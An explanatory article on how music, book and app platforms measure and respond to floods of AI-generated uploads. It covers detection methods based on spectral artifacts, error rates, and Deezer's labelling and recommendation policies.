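# How content platforms respond when AI-generated uploads rival or outnumber human ones

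## Open upload platforms and what "more than half" measures

An open upload platform is a site or store that lets almost anyone add items to its catalogue and earns money when the public plays, buys or downloads them. Spotify and Deezer do this for songs, Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) for books, Adobe Stock for pictures, YouTube for video, and the Apple and Google stores for apps. Generative models, which turn a short written request into a finished song, picture or text, now produce much of what these platforms receive. By late 2026, some music services were receiving more generated songs than human ones on their busiest days. Platforms have responded in ways that range from putting a small badge beside a song's title to deleting tens of millions of files.

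### How the platforms work

Authors upload manuscripts directly to Amazon's KDP, while musicians usually go through a distributor, a company that delivers songs to the streaming services and passes back the royalties. No editor decides whether the book or song deserves to be released. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes KDP as having no gatekeeping and almost no listing cost. Amazon does check books for rule-breaking, such as copyright infringement or misleading descriptions. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* mention machine learning, automation and human reviewers, and let authors appeal when Amazon removes a title. App stores are the exception, since they review each app before release.

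Audiences do most of the sorting of good uploads from bad, after publication. Zou and Xu (2026) describe the usual procedure on free video platforms in *After One-Click Video*. The platform shows a new clip to perhaps a hundred people, then to about five hundred if it does better than similar clips, and so on through larger pools. Payment also depends on use. A music service usually divides its royalty pool in proportion to streams, and YouTube gives the makers of long videos 55% of the net advertising revenue.

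All of this depended on making things being hard. Zou and Xu argue that the effort of production did the first round of selection for the platform, because most people never got as far as uploading. Zou's team used to need five days to make a five-minute science video built on motion graphics. Now a language model writes the animation code, and the team makes three to five videos a day, with Zou checking each one. Without the checks, it could make about twenty a day.

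In their argument, a platform has *T* trial views a day to divide among *N* new items, and each view yields *c* bits of information about quality. Each item then gets at most *cT/N* bits. Users' time fixes *cT*, so if *N* rises a hundredfold, each item gets a hundredth of the evidence.

Dilution lowers the share of good clips among those that pass a trial, even if the trials stay as accurate as before. Suppose 90% of good clips pass and only 10% of mediocre ones do. When 5% of new clips are good, about 30% of those that pass are good. When only 0.05% of new clips are good, that share drops below 0.5%.

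Zou and Xu chose these numbers for illustration, and they limit their argument to free, advertising-funded feeds. The argument applies only partly to a subscription music service. A subscriber who opens Deezer to play a favourite album gives no attention to untested songs, but an unknown singer looking for a first hundred listeners is much closer to the situation in the model.

More uploads may also be good for the audience. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) starts from the fact that nobody can predict which books will please readers. If twice as many books come out and the spread of quality stays the same, the hundredth-best book gets better. The paper found that average quality on Amazon, measured mainly by how many ratings a book collects, fell as monthly releases tripled. But the books ranked below the top 200 in a category and month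 were better than the books that used to hold those ranks. The paper estimates the gain to readers at about seven percent of consumer surplus (the value readers get beyond what they pay) in 2025, which is small next to a tripling of supply.

### Fully generated and AI-assisted

A fully generated item is one a model produced entirely from a prompt, with no human performance, writing or photography in the result. An AI-assisted item is one a person made using AI for part of the work. Most platform rules restrict fully generated items but not AI-assisted ones, so whether an upload is restricted often depends on where the platform draws the line between the two, which varies by platform.

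Labelling rules differ on a song whose writer plays the guitar and has a model sing the lead. Tidal's *AI Policy*, in the version before the ban announced in November 2026, applies only to wholly generated recordings, so this song keeps its royalties and carries no tag. The policy states that even a track that is 99% generated may go unlabelled. In the record industry's own scheme, described in IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026), the "AI-Assisted" label is only for recordings on which humans performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a generated lead vocal puts a song under "AI-Generated". Apple Music, according to Schmahl (2026), requires a tag wherever AI made "a material portion of the content", which seems to cover this song too.

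For books, Amazon counts text that an AI tool wrote as generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". An author who uses the same tool to brainstorm or fix errors has produced AI-assisted work and does not have to disclose it.

Tidal says it uses a narrow definition because detectors are unreliable on mixed work and it wants to avoid false positives, meaning human recordings that the software marks as generated. Amazon can use a broader definition because it asks authors to declare AI use, though Reimers and Waldfogel note that it doesn't share the answers with shoppers. The weakness of the narrow definition is that someone can add a human part to each of a thousand generated songs, and the songs will then fall outside both the rule and the statistics.

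### Three shares

When a headline reports that AI makes up half of the music on a service, it is almost always about new arrivals. Three different fractions are in play:

- Upload share: the part of new items arriving in a given period that is generated.
- Catalogue share: the part of everything the platform holds that is generated.
- Consumption share: the part of all plays, sales or downloads that goes to generated items.

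A hypothetical music service holds 100,000 songs, all made by humans. It starts receiving 100 new songs a day, 60 of them AI-generated, so its upload share is 60%. After 100 days it has added 10,000 songs, 6,000 of them generated, and its catalogue share is about 5.5% (6,000 of 110,000). During those 100 days, subscribers play songs a million times. Of the 6,000 generated songs, 5,760 get no plays and the other 240 get 20 each, for a total of 4,800 plays and a consumption share of 0.48%. If the service divides a $10,000 royalty pool by streams, $48 goes to generated songs.

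These figures describe the same hundred days, but they change for different reasons. If uploads continue at that rate for a thousand days, the catalogue share rises to 30% (60,000 songs out of 200,000), even if listening habits stay the same. If human musicians upload 20 songs a day instead of 40, the upload share rises to 75% with no increase in generated songs. Plays can also be faked. If bots account for 85% of the 4,800 plays of generated songs, real people played those songs 720 times, or about 0.07% of genuine listening.

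### Who has passed half

Two music services have reported days on which most new tracks were fully generated. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, and they make up more than half of its deliveries on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Tidal's share passed 60% on 6 November 2026, its worst day, but averaged 43% over 90 days (Giella, 2026, *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*). AppleInsider quotes Oliver Schusser, an Apple Music vice president, as saying in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI". None of the three services has reported a majority that lasted a whole quarter.

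The other two shares, of catalogue and of listening, are far lower. Tidal puts the generated share of its catalogue at 6.3%, and GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) warns against treating the 60% day as representative of the whole service. On Deezer, generated tracks get 1–3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025. On Apple Music, they get less than 0.5% of listening.

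Tidal's best-known figure is that 96% of its tagged tracks had no streams in three months. This counts tracks, not plays, so it doesn't show how much of people's listening went to the other 4%, which is still about a million recordings. Many human songs also go three months without a listener, so the figure needs to be compared with the rate for human music.

Amazon collects authors' declarations of AI use but publishes no total, so the figures for books come from outsiders using detectors. Reimers and Waldfogel ran the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 Amazon e-books through a commercial detector and found AI text in more than half of 2025 releases. This is the only majority here that covers a full year, but its definition is looser than that of the music figures because it includes any book whose opening the detector did not judge fully human. Few openings were mixed, though, as the detector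 classified about 95% as either all human or all AI.

They also checked the result without a detector. Monthly book releases rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. If all the growth came from AI, about two thirds of the new books would contain AI text, and the detector's figure for that year rose above 60%. The two numbers are reassuringly close, but both depend on data from outside Amazon. According to FlowingData (2026), Amazon has said its internal figures show less growth but has declined to share them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cautions that the accuracy of detectors varies sharply with how the text was produced.

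Generated books also sell much better, relative to their numbers, than generated songs stream. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the sample and 12.1% of sales, counting each book's pre-orders and first 90 days. By the second quarter of 2026, such books accounted for about a fifth of all sales observed in the sample. Readers of genres such as romance and crime fiction are buying generated work, even though streaming figures might suggest that audiences ignore it.

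Apps are the category with the least evidence. Outsiders have no equivalent of a book preview to run a detector on, and no public figures distinguish AI-generated apps from the rest.

### What a flood costs

Platforms and their users pay for a flood in four ways, and a low consumption share takes care of only some of them.

Review work grows with the number of uploads, regardless of how often people play them. Zou and Xu point out that if content grows a hundredfold, so does the work of checking it against the rules. The percentage of uploads that are AI-generated can therefore mislead as a guide to workload. A site that gets 100 uploads a day, 60 of them generated, has much less to review than one that gets 100,000, a tenth of them generated.

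AI uploads can make human work harder to find. Tidal defended its ban by promising that an artist's music would not be "buried under tracks no one asked for". Even an unplayed song can do some of this harm because, as GeekRadar notes, it can turn up in a search or sit on the wrong artist's page. The better measurements come from books. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books without AI text held about 88% of the top 25 sales ranks in the genres and months with the least AI text, and about 63% where it was most common. Something else about those genres could explain part of this correlation.

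Royalties follow streams and sales, so the consumption share is the relevant measure of how much money is moving away from human makers. For novels without AI text, revenue per book over the same launch period fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. However, Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were already active before 2023 have published more since then. Both findings can be true if those authors are writing more books and earning less on each.

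Generated songs can also deceive listeners. Deezer commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, which included a blind test with two generated songs and one real one, and 97% could not tell the difference. If passing meant getting all three right, about one in eight people would have passed by guessing at random, so the listeners did worse than chance. Perhaps they assume a singer is human unless something sounds clearly wrong. Some uploaders exploit that assumption, and Tidal has removed more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of impersonating artists by name.

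### What platforms can do about it

The available responses are few, and most platforms combine several of them.

- Detection: software examines each item and estimates whether a model made it.
- Disclosure: the uploader states that AI made the item or part of it.
- Labels: the platform shows the audience a mark that identifies the item as made with AI.
- Downranking: the item stays available, but the platform keeps it out of recommendations, playlists or default search results.
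- Demonetisation: the item stays available and earns nothing.
- Upload caps: the platform limits how many items one account may submit in a period. KDP's limit, which Publishers Weekly reported when Amazon introduced it, is three new titles a day.
- Review before publication: staff or software approve each item before the public can see it.
- Bans: the platform refuses generated items and deletes those it already holds. Bandcamp, a store where musicians sell directly to fans, adopted a ban in January 2026.

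None of the milder measures addresses all four problems. Labels help listeners who would otherwise be fooled but don't reduce reviewers' work. Demonetisation removes the royalty incentive but does little for a fan who searches for a singer and finds an impostor. A cap limits uploads per account, though a determined uploader can try opening more accounts.

A ban goes furthest, and its mistakes do the most harm. When a detector wrongly flags a musician's song, the musician gets an embarrassing badge under a labelling rule, loses income under demonetisation, and loses the song's place on the platform under a ban. Boles (2026), in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*, criticises Tidal on the same grounds, arguing that deleting tracks that almost nobody plays costs the company very little, while its detector's errors harm human artists.

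## How generated music is detected from the audio

How often a platform harms a musician by mistake depends largely on its detector, which works only from the sound. Much of what outsiders know about these detectors comes from Deezer, whose researchers publish their methods. In TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers*, Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, says the company had its first working detector in September 2023. The team started with complicated AI methods and later found that fairly ordinary signal processing could detect music from most generators.

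### From a sound file to a tag

A detector gets from a recording to a tag in five steps.

1. The recording is a list of tens of thousands of numbers per second that trace the sound wave. The software computes how much energy the sound has at each frequency in each short stretch of time. The result is a spectrogram, a picture with time running across and frequency running up.
2. The software reduces the picture to features, the measurements that bear on the question, such as the height of the spectrum at particular frequencies. A neural network works out its own features during training.
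3. A classifier, a formula whose weights come from songs of known origin, turns the features into a score between 0 and 1.
4. The platform compares the score with a threshold, a cut-off that it has chosen in advance.
5. A song that scores above the threshold gets a tag.

Choosing suitable songs of known origin is difficult. If the human examples are mostly classical and the generated ones mostly rap and pop, a classifier can score very well by recognising classical music. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) avoids this problem by making use of how most generators work. One part composes the song in a compressed code, and another part, the decoder, turns the code into a sound wave. The decoder usually comes from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress sound and restore it.

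The Deezer team took 25,000 tracks from the Free Music Archive, a public collection, and passed each one through nine autoencoder settings. The nine copies kept the original's tune, singer and file quality, so a classifier could learn only from the traces the decoder left in the audio.

A small neural network distinguished 0.8-second snippets of originals from those of copies with 99.8% accuracy using spectrograms and 95.2% using the raw sound wave. The team then tested it on 50 tracks that MusicGen, Meta's music generator, had made from text prompts, and it identified 99.9% of the snippets. This is a weaker test of new material than it looks, because MusicGen uses a decoder called Encodec, and the training set included copies made with Encodec.

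### Why a generator leaves evenly spaced peaks

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), also from Deezer, explains what the trace is. A decoder turns a slow sequence, perhaps 150 values per second, into a sound file with 48,000 values per second. It does this through several upsampling layers, each of which multiplies the rate by a whole number *k*, the layer's stride. Each layer inserts *k* − 1 zeros after every value and then smooths the result with a short filter.

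The peaks come from the zeros. Suppose the values s[0], s[1], s[2] and so on arrive at a rate of *f* per second. The strength of the sequence at a frequency *x* is the size of this sum:

S(x) = Σ s[n] · e^(−2πi·x·n/f)

Adding *f* to *x* multiplies the *n*th term by e^(−2πi·n), which equals 1, so the spectrum repeats every *f* hertz. The repeats normally go unnoticed because they lie above *f*/2, the highest frequency that a sequence with *f* values per second can represent.

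The layer then inserts its zeros, which add nothing to the sum. The value s[n] moves to position *kn* in a sequence that runs at *kf* values per second, so its time, *kn/kf*, is still *n/f*. The spectrum is therefore unchanged, but the limit has risen from *f*/2 to *kf*/2, and the repeats are now part of the sound.

This matters because the sequences inside a network usually have a large peak at 0 Hz. Their average isn't zero, partly because the layers add constant offsets. The upsampling layer copies that peak to *f*, 2*f*, 3*f* and so on up to the new limit. With several layers in a row, the strides multiply, and the rule becomes:

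spacing of the peaks = output sampling rate ÷ total upsampling factor

The 48 kHz version of Encodec has four layers, with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which together raise the rate by a factor of 8 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 320. Since 48,000 ÷ 320 = 150, the peaks are 150 hertz apart, and there are 161 of them from 0 to 24,000 hertz. The first layer raises the rate from 150 to 1,200 values per second and produces five peaks, from 0 to 600 hertz. The later layers repeat that pattern at higher frequencies.

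The smoothing filter has only a handful of values, so in practice its spectrum changes too slowly with frequency to cancel the series of narrow peaks.

The derivation doesn't depend on the music the model learned from. The Deezer team checked this by training a decoder called DAC four times, twice on the same music from different random starting points and twice on other collections. The peaks landed in the same places each time, with slightly different heights. Retraining a generator on entirely new songs therefore leaves the peaks in place, but changing its strides moves them. The peaks also appear without any help from the generator's maker, unlike a watermark, which the maker adds on purpose.

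The detector based on this averages the spectrum over the whole track, which blurs the melody but leaves the peaks in place. It then subtracts the smooth floor underneath and keeps the band from 5 to 16 kHz, where little melody remains. A logistic regression, which is a very simple classifier, gives weight to the frequencies where peaks are expected. On the open decoders DAC, Encodec and Musika, the detector identified at least 99.7% of copies and passed 99.9% of originals.

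The team also trained it on songs from Suno and Udio, two commercial generators, using a lower frequency band to suit the files. It correctly passed 99.97% of human tracks. Its results on generated songs depended on the version:

| Generator version | In the training data? | Songs identified |
|---|---|---|
| Suno v3.5 | Yes | 100% |
| Suno v3 | No | 100% |
| Suno v2 | No | 99.9% |
| Udio 130 | Yes | 100% |
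| Udio 32 | No | 39.8% |

The paper suggests that Udio changed its architecture between the two versions, which would have moved the peaks. SpecTTTra, a network with about 2,000 times as many parameters as this detector, reportedly caught 96% of the Udio 32 songs, so generated music must contain clues that the smaller detector doesn't measure.

### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Two rates describe how well a detector works: recall, the share of generated songs it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of human songs it wrongly flags. A lower threshold for flagging songs catches more generated ones but also wrongly flags more human ones.

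Suppose a detector scores 10,000 generated songs and 10,000 human ones. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Generated songs flagged | Generated songs missed | Human songs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9,500 | 500 | 200 |
| 0.80 | 8,800 | 1,200 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 1 |

A platform that only wants to keep generated songs out of its playlists might accept the middle row. One that deletes songs should prefer the last row, even though that means missing 3,000 generated songs.

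In *ArtifactBench*, Oh (2026) found that an academic detector called CLAM flagged 89% of generated songs at the usual threshold of 0.5, but also flagged 94% of human songs. Oh then set each detector's threshold on a separate group of songs, allowing at most 5% false positives. For CLAM, the only threshold that met this limit was above the highest score it could give, so it flagged nothing.

The public research version of Deezer's detector did better under the same procedure. It found 62% of the generated songs and wrongly flagged 7% of the human ones, slightly over the 5% limit because the test songs were not the ones used to set the threshold. The 7% combines a false positive rate of 2% on songs from the Free Music Archive with one of 21% on songs gathered from the web. The web group had only a few dozen songs, so the 21% is a rough estimate, but a musician's risk of a false accusation clearly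 depends on the kind of recording.

Oh points out that Deezer's own service runs a different system from this research version. *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (Singh and Marchandon, 2026) reports that the company trained its system on 94 million songs. Deezer's sales page, *Detect AI music*, gives a false positive rate below 0.01%, meaning that the system wrongly flags fewer than one human song in 10,000. The page gives no figure for recall, and a detector can easily reach a low false positive rate by flagging very little. However, Deezer's detector flags tens of thousands of tracks a day, so it can't be doing that to any great extent.

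Even a low error rate is little comfort to a musician whose work is wrongly flagged as AI. The distributor TuneCore flagged a song by the Jamaican dancehall veteran Papa Michigan as AI, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026). Michigan denied using AI at any stage and posted footage of the studio and the musicians who had played on the track. Few people can film such evidence after the fact, and a producer who works alone on a laptop has no other musicians to show.

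Researchers at Deezer and the engineering school Centrale Lyon want a person to review flagged songs. They write in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) that false positives can cause "irreparable financial and reputational harm" and that a detector's score should be one signal among others. If the detector is built on the peaks, the reviewer can look at the spectrum and see whether they are there, whereas a large neural network gives the reviewer only a score.

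### New generators and unfamiliar human music

The 99% scores all come from tests in which the songs resembled the training data. Afchar and colleagues were the first to question their own score. They retrained their network on one decoder setting at a time and tested it on the others. The network usually recognised other settings of the same decoder, but its recall was almost always close to zero on decoders from a different family.

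Altered audio caused similar trouble. Some common ways of processing a sound file made little difference, but others reduced recall to almost nothing. The network still correctly classified more than 99% of human tracks. It seems to detect traces learned in training and to label a track human when it detects none. Musicians are therefore rarely flagged by mistake, but fraudsters can evade detection with some kinds of processing.

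Training the detector further on the altered files restored its accuracy, as did training it on audio from a new decoder. But Afchar and colleagues expect new alterations and generators to keep appearing, and they compare a detector to antivirus software, which needs regular updates to stay effective.

Dugelay and colleagues tried to build some protection against altered audio into their detector's design. It slides the expected pattern of peaks along the spectrum and takes the best match, so it can still find the pattern after a common type of alteration that shifts the whole pattern. On altered songs from Suno v5, it reached an F1 score of 0.986, against 0.675 for the earlier Deezer method. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The new detector still has to learn each generator from examples, but once the features are ready, training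 takes under five minutes on a home computer's graphics card.

Deezer's commercial system covers Suno, Udio and Riffusion, and Wendel writes that the company can add practically any similar tool once it has example songs. Deezer also reports progress on detecting music from generators it has no examples from, but gives no figures. There will always be some delay between a generator's release and the update that detects its music, and nobody outside Deezer knows how long that delay usually is.

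Independent tests broadly confirm the weakness. According to later researchers, *The AI music arms race* (2025), which assembled 10,000 human and 20,000 generated tracks, found that detectors trained on one company's generated songs fail on another's.

*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, with 361,166 tracks, ten generators and eleven detectors. Its results on new generators are more encouraging than Deezer's from 2025. The best spectrogram networks often stayed above 95% balanced accuracy (the average of the share of AI songs caught and the share of human songs passed) on a generator left out of their training data. But several of the ten generators were trained on the same music libraries, which may have made them easier to catch as a group.

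The trained detectors often mistook human music for generated music when Liu and colleagues gave them 8,672 songs uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, when none of these generators existed. The best neural network wrongly flagged about 20% of the songs, and most of the others flagged more than 40%, including some that had scored above 99% on the main test. Deezer's peak-based method flagged 5.6%.

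A plausible explanation, which Afchar and colleagues had worried about, is that the networks may have learned how the files in their training data sound instead of how human music sounds. The human songs in that data came from YouTube and Jamendo, a music-sharing site. Measuring specific peaks protects a detector against this mistake but doesn't make it better overall. Deezer's method also missed many songs from the generators that Liu and colleagues left out, and they suspect that it does well on human music partly because it rarely flags anything.

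Commercial products did no better. Ircam, a French institute for sound research, advertises 99% accuracy and less than 1% false positives for its AI Music Detector. In MUSEBENCH, the product detected 71% of generated songs. Of the songs it flagged, 98.6% were generated, which in that sample implies a false positive rate of about 2%. Another product, Resemble AI, flagged 71% of human songs as generated. The companies may have tuned their products for generators other than these ten, but a platform that buys a detector can't assume the advertised figures will hold for its own uploads.

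### Songs that are only partly generated

Detectors are poor at telling fully generated music from AI-assisted music. Deezer's system measures how strong the markers of generation are, and Moussallam acknowledged in the TechRadar interview that "we can't really say that we only detect fully AI-generated songs". The system cannot determine who wrote the lyrics or whether a person played some of the parts.

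Detection can be harder when only part of a song is generated. A finished track is a mix of stems, the separate recordings of the voice, drums and other parts. If only the voice is generated, only that stem contains the peaks, and the human-played instruments can mask them.

In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) used 150 songs to test how a detector trained only on all-human and all-generated tracks handles songs that combine the two. They made the generated part by passing either the vocals or the accompaniment through Encodec, then mixed it back with the other part. At the original volume balance, the detector flagged 55% of the songs with generated vocals and 99% of those with generated accompaniment. It flagged 12% when the generated vocals were much quieter and 89% when they were much louder.

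The detector would therefore have about an even chance of flagging a song by the songwriter from the previous section, who plays the guitar and has a model sing the lead. It would almost certainly tag a song with a human singer and a generated band as fully generated. Generated accompaniment is easier to detect because drums and cymbals fill the high frequencies that the detector analyzes.

*How Much AI Is in This Track?* (Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested how a standard detector scores songs that are only partly generated. It defined the AI energy ratio as the energy of the generated stems divided by the energy of all the stems, and used 21,212 mixes made from 240 songs to cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The detector's typical score was about 0.05 when the ratio was below one half and about 0.97 when it was above nine tenths. A song with a ratio of 40% can therefore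 score 0.05, so the score is not the percentage of the song that is AI-generated.

A network trained to estimate the ratio did much better, with an average error of 0.076. But the same ratio can come from a generated drum kit or a generated singer, and most rules treat the two very differently.

Splitting a song into its stems and testing each one failed when Rigaud and colleagues tried it. When real vocals sat on a generated accompaniment, the detector flagged the vocals 95% of the time, apparently because the separation software had spread the peaks that mark generated audio across both parts. They got much better results by testing the whole song and using separation only to estimate how loud each part is at each moment. If the peaks get stronger whenever the singer comes in, the voice is probably generated. This method still flagged a fair number of real singers as generated, especially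 quiet ones.

Namballa, Rigaud and Hennequin (2026), in *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection*, have since built one model that can test any chosen stem. It performs well on vocals, drums and guitar but poorly on bass, whose energy lies in a narrow band of low frequencies. They consider separation quality the main obstacle.

Most of these experiments used human stems passed through a decoder rather than parts that a musician had generated with Suno and then mixed and mastered, so real hybrid songs may be even harder to detect. Generated music is also hard to detect when it plays quietly behind a voice. According to Rigaud and colleagues, *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring* (2026) reports F1 scores below 0.6 in that case.

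### Why text and code are harder

Audio detection works as well as it does because music generators leave marks in the sound waves they produce, which listeners would not notice. Text has no equivalent of the peaks in generated audio, since a sentence contains the same letters whether a person or a model chose them. A text detector has to rely on habits of phrasing, which people share and an editor can change in a few minutes. This helps explain why the accuracy of book detectors is so uneven. Afchar and colleagues had text checkers in mind as a cautionary example, because students wrongly flagged by these tools have had great trouble proving that they wrote their own essays.

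Songs contain both sound and words, so audio and text detection can be compared directly. *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts* (2025) describes a Deezer method that transcribes the sung words and then judges the text. It is more reliable than audio detectors when someone has altered the sound or used an unfamiliar generator, because the words stay the same. But Rigaud and colleagues, also at Deezer, describe the performance of lyrics-based detection as "limited". The origin of the lyrics also doesn't establish the origin of the music, since a human band can record lyrics from a chatbot and a model can sing a poem that a person wrote.

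Computer code probably contains even fewer clues for a detector than prose does, because the programming language dictates much of what a programmer types and formatting tools standardize the layout. An app store trying to find generated apps would have no equivalent of the comb of peaks at 150 Hz to look for.

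## Deezer: labelling generated tracks and keeping them out of recommendations

Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, began using its detector in January 2025 and has published upload figures every few months since. It allows generated tracks on the service but labels them for listeners and doesn't promote them. In 2026 it added harsher measures, including a plan to delete some of the tracks.

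### From the detector to a search switch

When Deezer announced the detector on 24 January 2025, it planned to label generated tracks for listeners and exclude them from recommendations (Deezer, 2025). By 16 April, it was already removing them from algorithmic recommendations, which software picks for each listener (Deezer, 2025). On 20 June, it introduced the labels and said the exclusion now also covered editorial recommendations, which its staff choose (Deezer, 2025).

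An excluded track loses the listeners who would have come across it through recommendations, but subscribers can still search for it, follow a link to it from social media or save it to a playlist.

The label appears on albums and means that the detector flagged at least one track. Deezer says that labelling whole albums reduces mistakes and makes the detector harder to reverse-engineer. The second reason makes some sense, because someone who uploads ten differently processed songs as one album learns only that the detector caught at least one of them, but they can get around this by uploading the songs as singles.

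The first reason is harder to follow. If one flagged track is enough, a human album with twelve tracks has about twelve times a single's chance of getting a wrong label, and the label also covers eleven songs that the detector passed. Album labels would reduce mistakes if Deezer waited for several flagged tracks, but its definition doesn't require that. By October 2026 Deezer had flagged over 42 million tracks and labelled over 14 million albums, or about three flagged tracks per album, so in practice most of the labelled albums must be short.

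Deezer's 2026 measures go further. In April, Deezer (2026) stopped storing high-resolution copies of generated tracks. On 21 July, Deezer (2026) announced that it would take down generated tracks that were used for streaming fraud or had not been streamed for at least six months. It is unclear how far the takedowns have got, because the background notes to Wendel's October announcement still list removing content among "potential future actions".

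In that October announcement, Deezer introduced a switch that hides generated tracks, and the artists behind them, from a subscriber's search results. *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* (Terroy, 2026) reported that the switch would arrive in December and would not cover AI-assisted tracks, which Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, called harder to detect.

Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 generated tracks. It advertises a false positive rate under 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag fewer than 10 of the roughly 95,000 human tracks Deezer receives each day, or at most about 3,500 a year.

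For those musicians, each measure makes the next one more likely. If the detector flags a new singer's song by mistake, the song loses the recommendations that might have brought the singer a first audience. It could then easily go six months without a play, which would qualify it for deletion. A human song that the detector passed can stay up even if it goes unplayed for just as long.

Generated tracks still earn royalties when real people play them. "If users want to listen to it, it needs to be remunerated," Lanternier told Terroy. According to Singh and Marchandon, 70% of subscriber revenue goes into Deezer's royalty pool, or €7 of a €10 subscription. If the pool is divided by streams, generated tracks' 1–3% share would be 7 to 21 cents of that €7, before Deezer removes the fraudulent streams that account for most of it.

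### Generated tracks came on top of human ones

Deezer usually publishes both the number of generated tracks it receives each day and their share of all deliveries, so we can calculate how many other tracks arrive. In January 2026, for example, Deezer (2026) reported 60,000 generated tracks a day, or 39% of deliveries. That implies a daily total of about 154,000 tracks (60,000 ÷ 0.39), of which about 94,000 were not flagged. The last column below counts these unflagged tracks as human, though they include AI-assisted music and any generated tracks that the detector missed.

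| Date | Generated tracks a day | Upload share | All tracks a day (calculated) | Human tracks a day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 111,000 | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 107,000 | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 147,000 | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 154,000 | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 170,000 | 95,000 |
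| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | About 180,000 | About 90,000 |

Apart from September 2025, human uploads hardly changed. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the daily total grew by about 70,000 tracks, and generated music accounted for 65,000 of them. These figures give no sign that musicians stopped uploading in large numbers as generated tracks increased.

The low figure for human uploads in the September row is much more likely to come from rounding than from a real drop of 14,000 tracks a day after April and a rise of 20,000 by November. Deezer (2025) wrote "over 30,000" tracks and "more than 28%". If human uploads were about 93,000 a day, a 28% share would mean 36,000 generated tracks, which is also "over 30,000".

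A figure from a month earlier is off in the opposite direction. Michigan Public (2025) reported nearly 30,000 generated tracks a day, or about 20% of uploads, which implies about 120,000 human ones. With 93,000 human tracks, the generated share would be 24%, so perhaps someone paired a new count with an old percentage.

The June row is also approximate, because 90,000 is a monthly average while the share is for peak days. If human uploads stayed at 95,000, the average share that month was a little under 49%. Terroy's article states that generated tracks make up more than half of daily uploads, without mentioning that this figure is for peak days.

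The daily figures also add up to less than Deezer's running total. Deezer flagged 13.4 million tracks in 2025. Even 90,000 a day from January to August 2026 would add only about 22 million, for a total of 35 million, but Wendel puts the total at over 42 million. The other 7 million may be older tracks already in the catalogue that Deezer recognised only after improving the detector. If so, some of the "human" uploads in the table were generated too. Spread over the twenty months, 7 million tracks would be more than 11,000 a day.

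### What listeners told Ipsos

Deezer has twice hired the polling company Ipsos to ask people about generated music. Deezer (2025) describes the first survey, which Ipsos ran online from 6 to 10 October 2025 with 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Ipsos used quotas to make each country's sample resemble its population. About 6,800 respondents used music streaming services.

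Deezer's survey opened with a blind test that 97% of participants failed. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three tracks were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. O'Brien's *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* reports that passing required three correct answers, so someone who got two right counted among the 97%.

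Even so, respondents did worse than chance. If the three answers were independent, a 3% pass rate means people got each track right only about 31% of the time. When O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people, one got all three right, and 43% of the individual answers were correct. Several said one generated song was so terrible that they took it for a trap and guessed it was real.

The bigger weakness is that the nine thousand listeners, though a large sample, heard only three tracks. A different three could have given a very different result.

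*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) is a better guide. Its participants heard pairs of songs, one human and one generated, and had to pick out the generated one. The human songs came from a collection of independent artists gathered in 2019, before Suno existed. When the pairs were chosen at random, listeners did no better than guessing. Scientific American, describing what appears to be the same study, reports 53% correct answers. When the two songs were very similar, listeners could tell them apart.

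Listeners on a streaming service don't usually hear a generated song next to a similar human one, so the random pairs are closer to ordinary listening. The 97% figure exaggerates how bad people are at recognising generated songs, but most listeners probably still need a label to know whether a song is generated.

They also say they want one. Deezer (2026) published the second survey on 17 November, with another 9,000 people in the same eight countries.

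| View of fully generated music | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services should label it | 80% | 80% |
| It threatens musicians' livelihoods | 70% | 69% |
| It should stay out of the main charts | 52% | 60% |
| Want to know when a service recommends it (streaming users) | 73% | 72% |
| Would like to filter it out (streaming users) | 45% | 41% |
| Would listen at least once out of curiosity (streaming users) | 66% | 61% |

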